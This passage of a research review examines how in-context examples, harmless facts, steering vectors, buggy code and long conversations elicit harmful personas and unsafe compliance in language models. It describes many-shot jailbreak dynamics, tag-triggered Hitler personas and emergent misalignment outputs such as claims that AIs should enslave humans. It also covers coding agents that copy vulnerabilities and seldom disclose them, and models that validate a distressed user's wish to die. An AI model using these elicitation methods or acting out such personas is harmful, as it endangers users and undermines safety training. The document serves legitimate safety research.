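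A network can keep the ability to interpret a pattern without becoming likely to produce it again. When Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned networks sequences containing only deleted expansions, the networks still assigned a low probability to another one. The Bayesian account can explain this, because the grammar picks each expansion independently, so a deleted expansion in pretraining was never evidence that more would follow. In GINC, by contrast, a whole document comes from one source, so each sequence is evidence about the next. If this explanation is right, a prompt can bring back a suppressed behaviour only if instances of that behaviour clustered together in the pretraining text, as insults presumably do.

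Arora and colleagues' comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B is the closest to practice. They report that instruction tuning lowered the prior probability of the unsafe behaviours, but a long series of examples still elicited them. They take this as further evidence that instruction tuning changes the model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge of them.

The fitted parameters do not look like the result of a change in the prior alone. For the harmful requests, the per-example probability was 0.85 in the base model and 0.39 in the instruction-tuned one, while $K$ rose from 0.015 to 0.035. For the personality questionnaires, the per-example probabilities rose from 0.53–0.63 in the base model to 0.98–1.00 in the instruction-tuned one, and $K$ fell by more than half. The individual values need some caution, because a fit can trade $K$ off against the ratio $P^+/P^-$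 without changing the log-odds. The probability for harmful requests also refers to one fixed opening phrase of a compliant answer, and an instruction-tuned model might comply in other words. Neither problem affects the simpler result that suppression worked in short prompts but failed in long ones.

### Diminishing returns

In Arora and colleagues' law, each example adds the same amount to the log-odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that later examples add less.

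They consider a target persona $c$, such as a psychopathic character, and its complement $c'$, which is everything else. If $o(c \mid x)$ stands for the odds of the persona after the prompt $x$, its probability is

$$p(c \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log o(c \mid x)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds back into a probability. The log-odds again combine a prior with evidence from the prompt, and the evidence term follows in two steps:

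1. Each of the $N$ examples in the prompt gives the answer that the persona would give. This answer counts against $c'$ by a fixed amount, so the evidence for the persona should grow in proportion to $N$.
2. Measurements of language models show that the loss on the $n$th example falls roughly as $A n^{-\alpha}$. Adding this up over $N$ examples gives about $\frac{A}{1-\alpha} N^{1-\alpha}$, so Bigelow and colleagues scale the evidence down to $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, with $\gamma = A/(1-\alpha)$.

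The second step is an empirical correction and does not follow from Bayes' rule. An ideal Bayesian has $\alpha = 0$ if the examples are independent given the persona.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) used an artificial task that controlled how much each example revealed, and there the evidence did grow linearly with the number of examples. In language models, $\alpha$ may reflect overlap between examples or a departure from Bayesian inference.

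The equation has one more term, for activation steering. To steer a model, researchers add a vector to its internal activations while it runs. Bigelow and colleagues obtained the vector by subtracting the average activations for one set of answers from those for a contrasting set. They argue that steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so it works like a change in the prior. The complete equation is

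$$\log o(c \mid x) = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the strength of steering, $a$ is its effect per unit and $b$ is the prior log-odds. The persona becomes more likely than not when the sum passes zero, at

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

examples.

For a hypothetical model with $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and no steering, the evidence equals the square root of the number of examples.

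| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

This model would appear safe in a test with four examples. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds moves the crossover from 36 examples to 25, and steering that subtracts 1 moves it to 49.

Diminishing returns also mean that lowering the prior delays the crossover more. If post-training makes the persona a hundred times rarer, $b$ falls to about −10.6 and the crossover moves from 36 examples to 112, though a long context window can still hold 112 short examples. If each example instead added a constant 1/6 of evidence, the crossover would also start at 36 but would move only to 64.

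### How well does the curve predict a persona?

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on questionnaires that ask whether the model would say a given statement. Each questionnaire matched a persona, including psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic ones and two that held that morality or life has no meaning. The answer that fit the persona was "yes" for half of the 1,000 items in each questionnaire and "no" for the rest, so a model could not adopt the persona just by repeating "yes". The prompts contained 0 to 128 answered items, formatted as earlier turns of a conversation. The researchers averaged results over 100 random prompts for each combination of prompt length and steering strength.

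In Llama 3.1 8B, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities on held-out data, and 0.97 for the crossover points. Two other instruction-tuned models gave similar results, with crossover correlations of 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. Steering towards a persona moved the curve left and steering away from it moved the curve right, as the equation implies. Very strong steering did not fit this pattern and moved the answers towards chance.

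A revision in March 2026 added Llama 3.1 70B, where the correlation was again 0.98. This larger model began to match the personas after only a few examples. The fit was weaker for traits the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science (0.87), but good for a sentiment task with permuted labels (0.96). The model needed many more examples to adopt the new labels than to adopt a persona.

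These correlations are weaker evidence of predictive power than they look. The held-out data were steering strengths that the researchers left out of the fit, for a model and persona whose other results they had already used. The parameters $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ were all fitted after the fact. Nobody has shown that they can be predicted from a model's training, or that a fit to one persona predicts another. A more useful test would be to fit the curve to the first few examples and predict the rest, as Arora and colleagues did on GINC.

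The equation also describes averages, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that it fits them better than the raw data. A particular prompt may elicit the behaviour after far fewer or far more examples than the average one. Averaging may also favour the Bayesian account, because it removes some of the effect of the examples' order. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction for a single prompt, and shows that averaging predictions over different orders can only reduce the expected error.

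Answering "yes" to a questionnaire item is also very different from manipulating a user, and most of the tests involved only two possible answers and two concepts. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) extends the approach to three personas and to statements that the model writes itself. Apart from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the models were small, and none was close to the most capable models of late 2026.

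Even a perfect fit would not show what the model is computing. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the same curve to a task without a persona. They gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B sequences of words produced by random walks on two networks, a grid and a ring, and measured whether the model's next word was a valid neighbour. A model could do this by inferring the shape of the network or by copying word pairs from earlier in the prompt. The fitted prior was lower for the grid, which takes more information to describe. This favours inference. But when they transferred internal activations between prompts, the effect came later in the network for word pairs that the receiving prompt did not contain, which suggests that copying matters too. They conclude that the model probably does both. An S-shaped curve for bad examples could likewise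 come from a mixture of inferring a character and copying its answers.

### Do all examples count as the same evidence?

Both equations account for the number of examples but not their content. A demonstration in which the assistant answers a dangerous request shows at least two things: that the assistant complies with requests, and that it complies with harmful ones. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) separates these two lessons by mixing such demonstrations with ones in which the assistant helps with something harmless.

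Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses. If the model learns a general rule of compliance, only the total number of demonstrations should matter. If it learns nothing new from harmless demonstrations, only the number of harmful ones should matter. The third hypothesis is that both numbers matter, and harmless demonstrations could then either amplify or dilute the effect of the harmful ones. They tested four instruction-tuned models on 1,404 harmful requests, with up to 128 demonstrations in the main comparison, and used a separate classifier to detect refusals.

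At every prompt length, the compliance rates of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B depended on the share of demonstrations that were harmful, not on the total number. GPT-OSS-20B barely reacted to demonstrations, harmful or not, so its results provide little evidence for or against any of the hypotheses.

To measure the effect of harmless demonstrations, Dai and Patel fitted

$$\text{log-odds of compliance} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1),$$

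where $N_h$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless (benign) demonstrations. A negative $\beta_2$ means dilution.

| Model | $\beta_2$ | Odds of compliance with 31 harmless demonstrations, relative to none |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 |

The last column is calculated from the coefficients. In Gemma and Llama, 31 harmless demonstrations roughly halve the odds of compliance. The small positive effect in GPT-OSS-20B has a p-value of 0.011, which probably overstates the evidence because the same requests appear many times in the data.

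OLMo's result is what a simple Bayesian model predicts. An assistant that answers dangerous requests presumably answers harmless ones too, so a harmless demonstration hardly distinguishes it from a well-behaved assistant. Dai and Patel suggest that in Llama and Gemma, harmless demonstrations reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. These models may instead respond more to the proportion of harmful demonstrations than to their number. In either case, the number of harmful demonstrations is not enough to predict compliance. When 16 of 64 demonstrations were harmful, Llama complied with 16–20% of requests in each of three orderings of the demonstrations, compared with 34% with no demonstrations. A curve in which every harmful example adds to the log-odds and nothing subtracts from them cannot produce this drop.

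Training affects how a model responds to harmless demonstrations. Dai and Patel repeated the experiment on OLMo checkpoints released from several stages of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, $\beta_2$ was +0.092, so examples of ordinary helpfulness made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The effect was gone after DPO and did not return after reinforcement learning. Preference optimisation therefore seems to have taught this model to separate helpfulness from compliance with harmful requests, which is more than a change in the prior. This evidence comes from a single family of models.

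The order of the demonstrations also mattered. In prompts with 32 demonstrations of each kind, compliance was highest when the harmful ones were closest to the final request. The gap between the most and least effective orders was about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Kossen and colleagues had similarly found that more recent examples had more influence in classification tasks. Neither equation can represent an effect of order, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

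Models can also pick up one feature of the demonstrations and ignore another. When every demonstrated answer began with the label "Answer:", Llama copied the label in 87% of its refusals, so a refusal does not mean that the demonstrations had no effect. Gemma, by contrast, almost never copied the format of the demonstrations when it refused.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful answers on a narrow topic led susceptible models to misbehave broadly when the prompt presented the answers as behaviour to continue, and that this effect depended on the framing rather than on mere exposure to the harmful text. The same answers can therefore be stronger evidence about the assistant under one framing than under another.

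Ordinary prose may have no natural unit of evidence to count. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model after each sentence of a story how happy or sad the story was. The ratings followed the plot, with happiness dropping when the hero fell into a hole and recovering when he rescued the creatures trapped there. The paper notes that the amount of evidence varies enormously with the text, which makes the curve hard to model directly. A steady curve is a reasonable approximation for a list of similar questions and answers, but a single sentence in a novel or a conversation could move the log-odds further than dozens of examples, or move them back.

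## Can harmless facts in a prompt bring out a harmful persona?

Most of the prompts described so far contained the bad behaviour itself, in the form of insults, harmful answers or a psychopath's replies to a questionnaire. But if a prompt works as evidence about who is speaking, innocent details that point to a harmful character should have a similar effect. Researchers first saw behaviour spread this way after fine-tuning, and later looked for it in prompts.

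### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

The term "emergent misalignment" comes from an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o learned to write insecure code without telling the user. According to a later article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the training set had 6,000 coding tasks, and the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new ones. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AIs should enslave humans.

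In one control, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The model trained on them did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its answers.

The training data do not have to be harmful. Marks and colleagues mention a model that was fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. Researchers fine-tuned another model on innocuous facts about Hitler, none of which named him, and it adopted his persona on unrelated topics. Such broad effects of narrow and often harmless data are called weird generalisation.

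Bad advice spreads from one topic to others in a fairly regular way. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on bad advice about one topic and measured how often they gave bad advice about others. The rate for medical questions predicted the rate for do-it-yourself questions along nearly the same line for all five models, when both rates were put on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, much as log-odds do. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median $R^2$ of 0.67 for unsafe advice.

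### The same effect from a prompt

Betley and colleagues made the first attempt to produce emergent misalignment through in-context learning alone, but reported in their conference presentation that they had been "unable to reproduce" it. Later experiments, including those in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, did produce broad misbehaviour from narrow examples in a prompt, but those examples were harmful.

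In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) put the harmless facts about Hitler from the fine-tuning research in the prompt, as questions and answers about matters such as his birthplace, daily habits and favourite music. They then asked the model who it was or what it thought about an unrelated matter. They asked each question in a separate conversation after the same facts and repeated this 20 times, which gave 100 answers per measure for each number of facts. Another model judged whether the answers about identity matched Hitler and scored the other answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

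Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half of the time after about 6 facts and almost always after 15. The curve was S-shaped and fitted the log-odds model of Bigelow and colleagues well. GPT-4.1 levelled off at around 90%. Alignment fell as the models adopted the identity, and with 32 facts it was 20–30% for Llama and 70–80% for GPT-4.1. The size of Llama's drop is uncertain, because the same post elsewhere gives a fall from about 92 to 53 on the five main questions.

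The effect also depends on the questions. On a broader set of 38, which covered daily life, science, ethics and AI's place in society as well as the usual misalignment questions, Llama's average fell only from about 91 to 74. Many of these questions gave the persona little chance to show. A 17-point drop is still considerable for a prompt with no harmful content, but the five main questions evidently exaggerate how much of the model's behaviour changes.

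Berczi and colleagues tried other material too, with mixed results.

| What the prompt described | Effect |
|---|---|
| The Terminator in 1984, when the character is a killer | Llama: about 30% evil answers with 32 examples; GPT-4.1: about 44% with one example, later 70–79% |
| The Terminator in 1995, when the character is a protector | 2–8% evil answers in both models |
| US presidents | 40–60% of answers related to a president or his era with 32 examples |
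| German cities | Essentially none with up to 90 examples |
| Israeli dishes | Essentially none with up to 90 examples |
| Archaic bird names | Essentially none with up to 90 examples |

All of this material came from research in which fine-tuning had produced weird generalisation, so the successes and the three failures together show that context can reproduce some of these effects but not others. Susceptibility also varied with the combination of model and persona. GPT-4.1 took on the Hitler persona less readily than Llama did, but it took on the Terminator persona much faster.

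A persona can also depend on a formatting cue. In one experiment, half the examples were facts about Hitler between special tags, and the other half were untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model identified as Hitler almost every time when the final question had tags, and stayed closer to the usual assistant otherwise. Swapping which half had tags reversed the pattern. A developer who tested this prompt only with untagged questions could miss the Hitler persona.

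Contrary facts in the prompt can undo some of the change when the persona comes from fine-tuning. Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts for five passes and then put answers typical of an AI assistant in the prompt. After two passes, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and these answers restored 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the answers restored only 14%. In the early versions of the model, the first four to eight contrary answers made the persona more likely, perhaps because their question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data. In a model fine-tuned to show the persona only with tags, tagged contrary facts eliminated the persona, while untagged ones raised its rate from 60% to 72%.

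### More personas and models

Kim, Berczi and Ududec followed up with a full paper on nine personas and thirteen models. The models adopted the persona's identity half of the time after 3 to 10 facts. Harmless personas reached full adoption with almost no misalignment, but with harmful personas, the models expressed the persona's characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. This comparison rules out the simpler explanation that a long and unusual prompt merely disrupts safety training, because facts about a harmless figure would then cause misalignment too.

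Other researchers got slower and less reliable adoption with the same method. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used it on Llama 3.3 70B with ten historical figures and five generic types, such as a Renaissance adviser. Average identity adoption was 10% with 6 facts and 50% with 32. Adoption reached 80–100% for the more famous characters but stayed at zero for obscure ones. Presumably, the model can adopt a character only if its pretraining text contained enough about them.

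Models can also infer a persona from facts before they are trained as assistants. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 90 to 102 biographical facts about Hitler to versions of OLMo 3 32B saved during pretraining. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the model gave Hitler's name about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as who its personal doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next. Giving the right name is therefore weak evidence that a model has connected the facts into a coherent character.

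### One persona or many exceptions?

Marks and colleagues offer an explanation in their persona selection model. They propose that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Somebody who puts security flaws into code unasked is probably malicious or careless, whereas somebody who writes the same code on request is just being helpful. This difference explains the control experiment. The text of a prompt also affects which character is likely to speak next. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* similarly argues that models act on personas consistent with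 the behaviour in their context.

The prompt could come from a different persona or from the usual Assistant with a few odd answers, such as one about its birthplace and another about its taste in music. Berczi and colleagues argue that the model infers a whole persona because one broad persona explains many scattered facts better than a separate exception for each. They call this effect a Bayesian Occam's razor.

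Each fact multiplies the odds of the persona, as each insulting post did in the example of the hostile thread. If an answer has probability $a$ when the persona is speaking and $b$ as an isolated exception, prior odds of $\pi$ become $\pi (a/b)^k$ after $k$ facts. The persona is very improbable at first, but that low prior counts only once, whereas explaining the facts without the persona requires another unlikely exception for each one. With the invented values $\pi = 10^{-8}$, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.02$, which put the crossover near 6 facts, the odds are about 1 to 10 after five facts, 2.4 to 1 after six and 61 to 1 after seven. The persona also changes what answers to expect on other topics, because it comes with views on ethics, politics and much else, which a list of exceptions does not imply.

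A harmless fact can be strong evidence for a particular persona. One answer in the set that Wen and colleagues used gives the name of Hitler's dog. The name is harmless, but the answer fits hardly anyone other than Hitler.

Berczi and colleagues explain all three failures by arguing that facts about cities, dishes or birds do not point to one coherent character. This can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on archaic bird names did make a model answer as if it were living in the 19th century, so the model must have learned some suitable concept in pretraining. A prompt full of old bird names may instead lead the model to infer a simple, narrow rule, "use the old names", which explains every example without a persona. But the same rule would also fit the fine-tuning data, and it is unclear why models generalise beyond it after fine-tuning but not from context.

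The persona selection model is also hard to test, because almost any behaviour is typical of some character, and Marks and colleagues can attribute any behaviour that isn't to poor simulation. They are unsure how complete the account is.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, tested one boundary of the theory with prompts in which a user announces that a coin flip will decide between a harmless and a harmful task. The text stops just before the result. The next word belongs to the user, so the Assistant's preferences should not influence it. Base models mostly treated the coin as fair. Most of the post-trained models favoured the result that led to the harmless task, and Qwen 2.5 14B gave it about 83% of the probability. The results don't establish whether the Assistant's influence extends beyond its own turns or post-training has changed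 the predictor that simulates all the characters. If post-training has changed the predictor, some of its effects might remain even when a prompt brings in a different character.

### Is the model only playing a part?

A reader who tried to replicate the Hitler experiment raised the main objection in the post's comments. After 15 facts, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes wrote that the user seemed to be building a profile of someone, then described that person's likely views in the third person. The reader suspected that the model was following an implied instruction to play a role, in which case the experiment would reveal little about its persona.

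The reader had put all the questions and answers into a single user message. Kim and colleagues presented the facts as ordinary conversation turns, which makes them look like the assistant's own earlier answers. A list in the user's message is evidence about someone the user is describing, so a third-person answer is reasonable. The failed replication is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems.

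The researchers largely accepted the objection. They had seen the same remarks, and agreed that models recognise what the user wants and that persona induction through context "is largely role-play". But they maintained that it is still a form of persona selection, since many models also take on the character's typical behaviour. They suggested that the difference from fine-tuning may be whether the model is "aware" that it is playing a character. Their early experiments indicated that fine-tuned personas go deeper.

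The saved versions of OLMo 3 complicate the objection because they inferred the same identity without post-training, and so without an Assistant that could play along with a user. Inferring who is speaking is evidently part of ordinary text prediction. A post-trained model might both infer the speaker's identity and recognise a request for role-play.

Whether the model is playing a role or its persona has changed matters a good deal for predicting what it will do next, though not to someone who receives a harmful answer. A role should end when the user asks the model to stop, whereas a changed persona should also affect tasks where nobody has asked it to act. Several experiments have looked for such differences.

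One approach is to ask the model to step out of character. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to their post, scored how firmly a model held an identity and, separately, how far its values drifted towards harm. It tested Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie on three models. With examples in the context, the models usually adopted the name but dropped it readily when asked, and the study classed all of these cases as surface role-play. After such a prompt, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. When a two-sentence system prompt told it to be Voldemort, it answered the same question in character. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed with examples in the context.

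These scores are sensitive to wording. On one item about a fine-tuned persona, the rate fell from 80% to zero when the researchers replaced a leading question with an open one. The samples were also small, with only eight per question for most combinations of model, persona and method. Still, the contrast between the two Voldemorts shows that personas with the same name can behave very differently, even in the same model.

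Role-play with fictional characters gives similar results. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play characters from books and scripts, and compared their decisions with the same models' choices without the persona. In three out of four choices, the character would have accepted the model's default. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character. This fits the idea that some effects of post-training persist when a model plays a role, although openly describing a character in the prompt is a different test from giving scattered facts.

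Sturgeon and colleagues looked for a change in what the model represents as true. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish true from false statements using the model's internal activations. They tested it on claims that a historical figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as the existence of an ether that carries light. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, fine-tuning Llama on in-character answers raised such claims by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version, falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28. When asked "Are you sure?", the model fine-tuned on in-character answers defended its claims 14% of the time, and the misaligned model 56%. They found that system prompts and biographical facts in the context, like in-character fine-tuning, changed what the model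 said without much change in how it represented the truth.

This is the best evidence for the role-play reading, but it has weaknesses. With 32 facts in the context, the model adopted the identity only about half the time, so a small average change partly reflects cases where it adopted no persona. The comparison also mixes different kinds of claim, with outdated science used to test the historical figures and mostly harmful falsehoods used to test emergent misalignment. None of the fifteen personas was a figure like Hitler.

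Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, go further and argue that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. In their fine-tuned models, answers were less harmful the further the question was from the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.75 across four models. Neither eight harmful demonstrations in the context nor a system prompt telling the model to be evil produced this decline. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured distance from the fine-tuning data, which the prompted models were not trained on. A fairer comparison would measure distance from the demonstrations in the prompt.

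To separate role-play from a changed persona, researchers would need to give one model the same harmful character through context and through fine-tuning, then compare the two versions when they adopt the identity equally often. The tests should ask the model to drop the character, give it a practical task that doesn't call for one, and check whether it states falsehoods that this particular character would believe. If the in-context persona disappeared in the first two tests and didn't affect the model's answers in the third, role-play would be the better description. If it persisted, the harmless facts would have changed more than the style of the model's answers.

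## Do ordinary conversations and past actions have the same effect?

Most of the prompts described so far were lists of examples or facts that researchers put together for experiments. In ordinary use, a model also reads half-finished sentences, other people's code, long conversations and records of earlier actions. Bad behaviour can follow these too, and each case has at least three competing explanations.

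The context may have selected a kind of text or character that the model learned in pretraining. If so, a base model should also show the effect, which should spread to behaviour that was not in the context. Alternatively, the model may be following instructions, as post-training taught it to do, and the effect should then shrink when the prompt contains none. Or the model may just repeat patterns it has read, without any wider change in behaviour. Attention heads that copy errors, which the next section covers, could cause this repetition on their own.

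### Innocuous openings, toxic continuations

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and cut each one in half. They gave the first halves to five language models, including GPT-2 and the largest GPT-3, none of which had been through assistant training. For each first half, each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and a commercial classifier scored them for toxicity. After a non-toxic first half, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic ranged from 44% to 60% across the models. After a toxic first half, it ranged from 82% to 90%.

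Drawing 25 continuations can make a rare event look common, because a 50% chance of at least one toxic continuation can come from an average rate as low as 2.7% per continuation. GPT-2 produced something toxic in 33% of batches with no prompt, compared with 48% after non-toxic openings and 88% after toxic ones. The non-toxic openings therefore added fairly little to the unprompted rate.

Some of these openings were also less harmless than they looked. Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of toxicity, so half of the full sentences were toxic, usually in either the opening or the continuation but not both. At least a third of the non-toxic openings therefore came from toxic sentences. Some of the openings that led every model to produce toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". An insult may simply have been a good prediction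 of what came next.

This is still some of the cleanest evidence for selection from pretraining, because the prompt contained no instruction to obey and no toxic wording to repeat. As expected, the 48% rate fell to 23% when Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic documents, and rose to 77% when they used toxic ones. The results from toxic openings are more ambiguous, since a model could continue those by matching their vocabulary.

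Post-training has reduced the effect but not removed it. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested seven small open models on a different set of openings.

| Model | Toxicity after non-toxic openings | Toxicity after toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
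| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 4.7% | 79.3% |

These figures are probably the share of prompts that led to toxic text. The paper describes them as average toxicity scores, but several are higher than the expected *maximum* score for the same model, which is impossible for an average. If they are shares, a toxic opening added about 5.7 to the log-odds of toxic text in the base Llama and 4.2 in the tuned one. Instruction tuning lowered the baseline and weakened the effect of the opening, but not enough to make toxic continuations rare.

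### Code that already has bugs

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. Its developers tested whether buggy code in the prompt would lead Codex to write more bugs. They placed three other solved problems before each of 158 short programming problems. The solutions were either all correct or all subtly wrong, with errors such as off-by-one counts that often trigger no warning when the code runs.

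Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code regardless helped only a little. Codex also performed below its ability in a control with no solutions in the prompt. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code than small ones, even after buggy examples. The same paper classes the result as unwanted imitation, on the grounds that buggy code in the pretraining data is usually followed by more buggy code.

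The model is unlikely to have written bugs out of obedience, since the only instruction in the experiment asked for correct code. A more serious worry is that the strange input may have confused it. Codex's developers thought this unlikely because such bugs are common on GitHub. A direct control would put equally odd but correct code in the prompt. If that lowered accuracy as much, imitation would not be needed to explain the result. Copying does not fully explain the result either, because each bug belonged to a different problem and repeating the line would seldom have made sense.

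Some later figures look more dramatic but are less informative. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), the share of problems that models solved fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3.1% when the function they had to finish contained a potential bug. But the models could succeed only by working around the bug, and they may have lacked the skill to do so. Models can also reproduce bugs they memorised in training. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that 82.61% of the bugs one model wrote in bug-prone code matched buggy code from its training data. A count of bugs is therefore weak evidence about the effect of context unless it can be compared with a count from a clean context.

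The best recent experiment is in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). It tested coding agents, which are models that can explore files, edit them and run programs, on 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task was to fill in a missing piece of code where a known memory-safety flaw could occur. Every project had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check and one in which it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time with the checks present and 42% without them. Across five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points.

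The gap was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application next to existing ones that they did not need to consult. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of correct and secure new ones by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure existing applications raised it by 4.4.

Sun and colleagues also used these web applications to test how far the effect spreads. If insecure code made an agent write like a careless programmer, the agent should also make other kinds of mistake. They chose neighbouring applications whose flaws could not occur in the new one, and told the agents to follow the existing style. Security changed only slightly, improving for some agents and worsening for others. This fits better with agents continuing a specific pattern than with agents selecting a careless character.

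Instruction-following probably explains part of the effect. Telling agents to follow the project's conventions widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points, and telling them not to introduce bugs from existing code narrowed it. But the gap was large even without either instruction. Developers may also reward agents in post-training for code that fits its surroundings, which would teach them to match existing code without being asked. Running the base versions of the same models on the same files could distinguish this learned habit from ordinary text prediction.

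The agents could often find the flaw in their insecure code when asked to review it; three of them identified it in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they cited similar vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases. They rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 raised it in 11.8% of its final messages about insecure code, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

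By contrast, *SoK* (2025), an earlier study of security in AI-written code, found no significant increase in vulnerable output when six models were shown a vulnerable function rather than its repaired version. That test used a single short function, and the baseline rate of vulnerable code was already about 45%. The agents in Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks could not do their work without using the surrounding project, which may be why its flaws had a much larger effect.

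### Conversations that move a model away from the Assistant

A conversation need not contain any flawed example to copy. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how conversations change a model's internal state, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They first looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates its usual Assistant character from others:

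1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and asked the model 240 questions under each prompt. This gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. A second model judged whether each answer actually played the role, and they discarded the answers that did not.
3. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the remaining answers, which turned the role into a vector.
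4. They averaged the activations for ordinary Assistant answers in the same way, and subtracted the mean of the vectors for fully played roles.

The resulting vector is the Assistant Axis. A response's position on it is the dot product of its activations with this vector, so a high value means that the model is close to its usual character. The axis closely matches the direction in which the roles differed most, which Lu and colleagues found without using the Assistant's position. Evaluators and consultants were near the Assistant's end, and bards and ghosts were near the other.

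The researchers then had three other models play users in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. Conversations about coding and writing kept the tested models close to the Assistant. Therapy-like conversations, and philosophical ones about whether AI systems are aware, moved all three tested models steadily away from it. In separate case studies, Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that they had awakened it, and Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

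As the model drifted, its position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in that position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. This does not look much like the steady accumulation of evidence in the Bayesian curves, but it does not rule out accumulation, because what a user writes next also depends on the conversation so far. In one case study, a few practical questions brought Qwen back from the role of an insider trader's informant, after which it refused a further harmful request about half the time.

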